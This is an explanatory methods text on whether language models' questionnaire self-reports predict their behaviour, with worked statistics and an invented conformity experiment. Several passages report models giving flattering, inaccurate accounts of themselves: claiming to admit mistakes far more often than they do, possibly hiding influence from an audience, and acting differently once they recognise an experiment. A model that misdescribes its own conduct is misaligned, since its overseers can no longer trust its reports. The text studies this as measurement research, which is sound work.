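The simplest cause is a scoring mistake. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes one in an audit of models as survey respondents. The audit stored people's answers to 13 reverse-keyed items in flipped form but left the models' answers unflipped, so a person and a model with the same positive attitude got opposite scores. This mistake roughly doubled the apparent difference between models and people on those items, and correcting it changed which model came out best.

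### Noise, narrow range and few models

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of behaviour)

Suppose self-report and behaviour correlate at .20, and their reliabilities are .90 and .40. The square root of .90 × .40 is .60, so the corrected correlation is .20/.60 = .33. This estimates how strongly the two would correlate if neither measure contained noise.

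In Contreras's study of 25 models, the reliability of the human ratings of behaviour ranged from .31 to .62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at only about .55 to .78. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation for verbosity from .40 to .71, but moves the one for guardedness only from −.14 to −.18. Noise in the ratings therefore does not explain why self-reported guardedness failed to match rated guardedness. The correction also adds no information. Dividing the ends of the interval for verbosity by the same factor gives a range of about −.3 to 1.2, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1.

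The corrected correlation depends on which reliability goes into the formula. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes consistency across repeated runs of one prompt, across different wordings, and across settings and model versions. If the questionnaire's reliability were .90 across runs but only .40 across wordings, using the lower figure would raise the corrected correlation from .33 to .50. A stable response bias makes the questionnaire look reliable, so the correction is too small.

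A narrow range of scores also lowers a correlation. Suppose self-ratings correlate .50 with behaviour across a varied set of models. In a set whose ratings vary only a third as much, the correlation would be about .19, even if a one-point difference in rating still went with the same difference in behaviour. If all the scores are identical, no correlation can be calculated. Scores were nearly identical when *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* measured sycophancy after questions about independent judgement, with 99.7% at the bottom of the scale.

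With few models, the estimate is also very uncertain. A correlation of .20 across 25 models has a 95% interval from about −.21 to .55, so one study could find no relationship and another a strong one without any real disagreement. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, significance tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12%. The usual advice is to have about 50 models.

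### A thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If the conclusion is about differences between models, 20 runs of one model count as one observation, so more runs do not make up for having few models. With fewer than five models, *A validity-guided workflow* recommends treating the results as a description of those models only.

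The same problem arises with questions. Answers to one question resemble each other, so each extra run adds less than an answer to a new question would. Didenko and colleagues give the standard formula from survey research:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of answers per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher runs a model 100 times on each of ten geography questions, and ρ is .30. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × .30 = 30.7. For a claim about geography questions in general, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 1,000/30.7, or 33, independent answers.

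*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the resulting outputs as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every output separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

### Opposite signs between and within models

The choice of unit of analysis can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose three models each answer easy and hard questions in the presence of a group, then rate the group's influence from 1 to 7.

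| Model | Easy questions: rating | Easy questions: switched | Hard questions: rating | Hard questions: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 60% |
| B | 3.5 | 30% | 4.5 | 40% |
| C | 5.0 | 10% | 6.0 | 20% |

Within every model, the rating is higher where the model switched more, so the correlation is +1, and an experimenter working with any one of the models would find its ratings informative. But the models with higher average ratings switched less, so the correlation between the models' averages is −1. Someone who used the self-ratings to choose the most independent model would pick A, which is the worst choice.

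Pooling all six points mixes the two correlations. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives the general formula, where B and W are the shares of the variance in ratings and in switching that lie between models:

pooled r = √(B × W) × r between + √((1 − B)(1 − W)) × r within

In this example, differences between models account for 86% of the variance in ratings and 91% of the variance in switching, so the pooled correlation is about −.77. That figure doesn't accurately describe the relationship between ratings and switching, either across the models' averages or within any single model.

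In real data, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks (a standardised coefficient of .63 in the expected direction, across 11 models), but changes in neuroticism within a model barely predicted risk-taking. None of the paper's seven comparisons for the more specific questionnaires reversed sign. The neuroticism result is tentative because it is one of eight such tests on few models, and another significant result was in the opposite direction to the human pattern.

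### Eight explanations for one result

In the invented conformity experiment, 40 of 100 agents switched from Rome to New York after seeing the group's answers, compared with 4 in the control condition. The average influence ratings were 2.1 and 1.9, respectively.

The averages make this gap look somewhat larger than it is, since only about 36 of the 100 agents switched because of the group. If those 36 had all given a 7 and the rest had averaged 1.9, the overall average would have been only 3.7. But the observed difference of 0.2 would mean that the 36 rated the group's influence only about half a point higher than the others did, which is still very little for something that changed their answers.

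If the gap is still there after the statistical checks, the researcher can add a condition to test each remaining explanation. The researcher should make the same change to the control agents that each new condition makes.

| Explanation | Added condition | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased scale:** agents pick low numbers whatever the statement | Add the statement "I ignored the group's answers" | Low ratings for both statements | A low rating for influence and a high one for ignoring the group |
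| **Mismatched question:** "influenced" is too vague | Ask whether the other answers made New York seem more likely to be correct | Ratings differ clearly between treatment and control | Ratings still hardly differ |
| **Separate sessions:** the rating came from a conversation without the group | Take the rating in the same session, after the second answer | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same |
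| **Trained self-description:** post-training favours claims of independence | Show the agent its own transcript as that of another copy of the model, and ask how far the group influenced that copy | A higher rating for the other copy than for itself | Equally low ratings for both |
| **Audience effects:** agents hide influence from the group | Say that the group will not see the rating | Ratings rise after the wrong answers but not in the control | Ratings do not rise, or rise equally in both |
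| **Recognition of the experiment:** agents act out a participant who conforms and denies it | Present the five answers as entries in a shared file | The gap appears only when the task looks like an experiment | The gap is similar in both versions |
| **Unstable answers:** chance variation hides a real difference | Repeat the rating in 20 discarded copies of each conversation and average it | Averaged ratings are higher for agents that switched | Averaged ratings are unrelated to switching |
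| **Separate internal sources:** ratings and choices depend on different representations | Steer an open-weight model along directions that change switching, then along others that change ratings | Each direction changes one output and leaves the other alone | The same directions change both |

In the experiment as described, separate sessions can't explain the gap, because each agent gave its rating in the same conversation where it had switched. A bias toward low ratings could explain it, because both averages are near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room for a difference to show.

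The added statement also helps distinguish a biased scale from trained self-description. An agent trained to present itself as independent should deny being influenced and agree that it ignored the group, whereas an agent that prefers low numbers should reject both statements. An agent that the group didn't influence would give the same answers as the agent trained to seem independent, so the researcher also needs the test with another copy's transcript.

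Trained self-description is a serious possibility because models can describe good habits they rarely show. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares 14 models' multiple-choice answers about their habits with what they do in everyday tasks. The questions asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour. In 96.4% of answers, the models said they openly admit mistakes, but they did so in 22.9% of the observed cases. *AgentHabit* also compares each model's self-report with the behaviour of the other 13. If a self-report fits the other models' behaviour as well as it fits the model's own, it probably describes a shared idea of a good assistant.

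In Contreras's study, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that training always makes models claim more caution or independence than they show.

An accurate self-report can still differ from behaviour if the question doesn't match the situation tested. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that says it tends to recommend considering the other person's perspective, but advises against it when that person's opinion is clearly harmful. The model's statement can still be true as a generalisation. Similarly, an agent that calls itself independent may reasonably follow five people on a question it finds hard. This explanation is weaker for the Rome question, which should be easy.

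Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't rule out unstable answers. *A validity-guided workflow* points out that even identical answers to one prompt don't show how the model would respond to a different wording.

Evidence for separate internal sources can also have a simpler explanation. Martorell and Bianchi found that models' ratings of their own happiness, interest and focus were related to one another in ways that the matching internal readings did not explain. The ratings may have their own source, but a general preference for high or low numbers would produce a similar pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used steering to change each output separately, though they tested only risk-taking in four small models.

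Several explanations can be true at once, so a researcher can compare how far each condition narrows the gap. Suppose the more specific question raises the treatment rating from 2.1 to 3, and agents rate the other copy's transcript at 5, while the control ratings stay near 2. The vague wording would account for part of the gap, and agents' reluctance to describe themselves as influenced might account for more.

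Running all eight tests also makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and none of the explanations were true, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 34%. The researcher should therefore choose one or two main tests in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

### What kind of evidence is a self-report?

Researchers who agree on the results can still disagree about what self-reports are. Contreras thinks post-training may teach models to produce a coherent description of a helpful assistant without making their behaviour match it. On this view, a self-report is the output of a learned rule for what to write when someone asks the model about itself. Contreras concludes that claims about a model's caution or helpfulness should rest on rated samples of its behaviour.

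*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* treats self-report as diagnostic under stated conditions, mainly that the question is specific and the behaviour is stable across conversations. But it also says that a self-report that works for one task may fail for another.

A third position is that answering a questionnaire is one more behaviour and carries no more weight than any other. *A validity-guided workflow* comes closest to this. It recommends naming a measure after what the model did, such as "response-organization tendency", and using a human term such as "conscientiousness" only after showing that the measure works equivalently in people and models. A researcher who took this approach would call the influence rating a tendency to attribute an answer to the group. They would still need to test whether it predicts switching, as they would for any other pair of behaviours.

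A training experiment would help test the first position, that self-description is a separate policy. If it is, training a model to follow groups more often should leave its self-reports unchanged, provided the training never describes the behaviour. Betley and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues trained models in this way on other choices and found that their reports did change. That counts against the strongest version of the view, in which self-description is entirely independent of behaviour. A trained answer can also be accurate, since Plunkett and colleagues' models became better at describing their own preferences after further training on correct reports.

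To choose between the other two positions, a researcher could predict how often an agent will switch across 50 new questions, using the agent's self-report, another model's forecast for that agent, and the agent's behaviour on five earlier questions. If adding the self-report to the other two predictors improves the prediction, it carries information that they lack. If it does this on new models and tasks whenever the stated conditions hold, the diagnostic view is right. If it adds nothing, the researcher has no reason to treat it differently from any other output.

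Until someone runs such tests, the third position is the best default. It requires evidence for each use of self-reports without assuming that they are uninformative. Under this default, the first position may explain particular failures, and a researcher has to establish the second for each model and task.

### When the claim is about people

Correctly explaining the gap in agents would not show that people have the same gap. Researchers often show that a model matches people in one experiment and then use it in place of people in a related one. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiments to run on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis about human behaviour.

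One of the two conditions for directly replacing people with models is that the model's training data contains neither the experiment nor others of its kind. Asch-style conformity experiments clearly fail this condition. Checks are generally rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with human data on new scenarios.

The second condition is that the model's errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. A constant error cancels out when the researcher compares experimental conditions. But if agents' influence ratings are too low only after they see the group's answers, the experiment could show no effect on self-report even though people would report one.

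High accuracy doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using its labels gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To be confident that the errors were harmless, a researcher would have to know how people respond, and would then have little need to simulate their responses.

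Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend statistical calibration for confirmatory work. The researcher collects human responses, has the model predict the same people's responses, and uses the errors to correct a larger set of simulated ones. One version of the estimate for an average is:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the larger simulated group)

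Suppose 30% of 200 human participants switch to New York. The model predicts 45% for those 200 people and 43% for 5,000 simulated people from the same population. With λ (lambda) set to 1, the estimate is 30 − (45 − 43) = 28%. The model's overestimate of 15 points cancels out because it affects both predictions. The 2-point difference between the predictions suggests that the human sample was slightly more inclined to conform than the population. In practice, the researcher tunes λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the human average.

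The method works only if the real and simulated participants represent the same population (or the researcher reweights them), the model has not trained on the real participants' responses, and the human sample is large enough to estimate the errors. To support a claim about a gap, the researcher also needs both an answer and an influence rating from each person, because a model that predicts people's choices well may predict their self-reports badly.

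So far, simulated participants have only modestly reduced the need for human data. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. If the human sample needed for calibration is already large enough to answer the question, adding simulated participants may not be worth the extra work.
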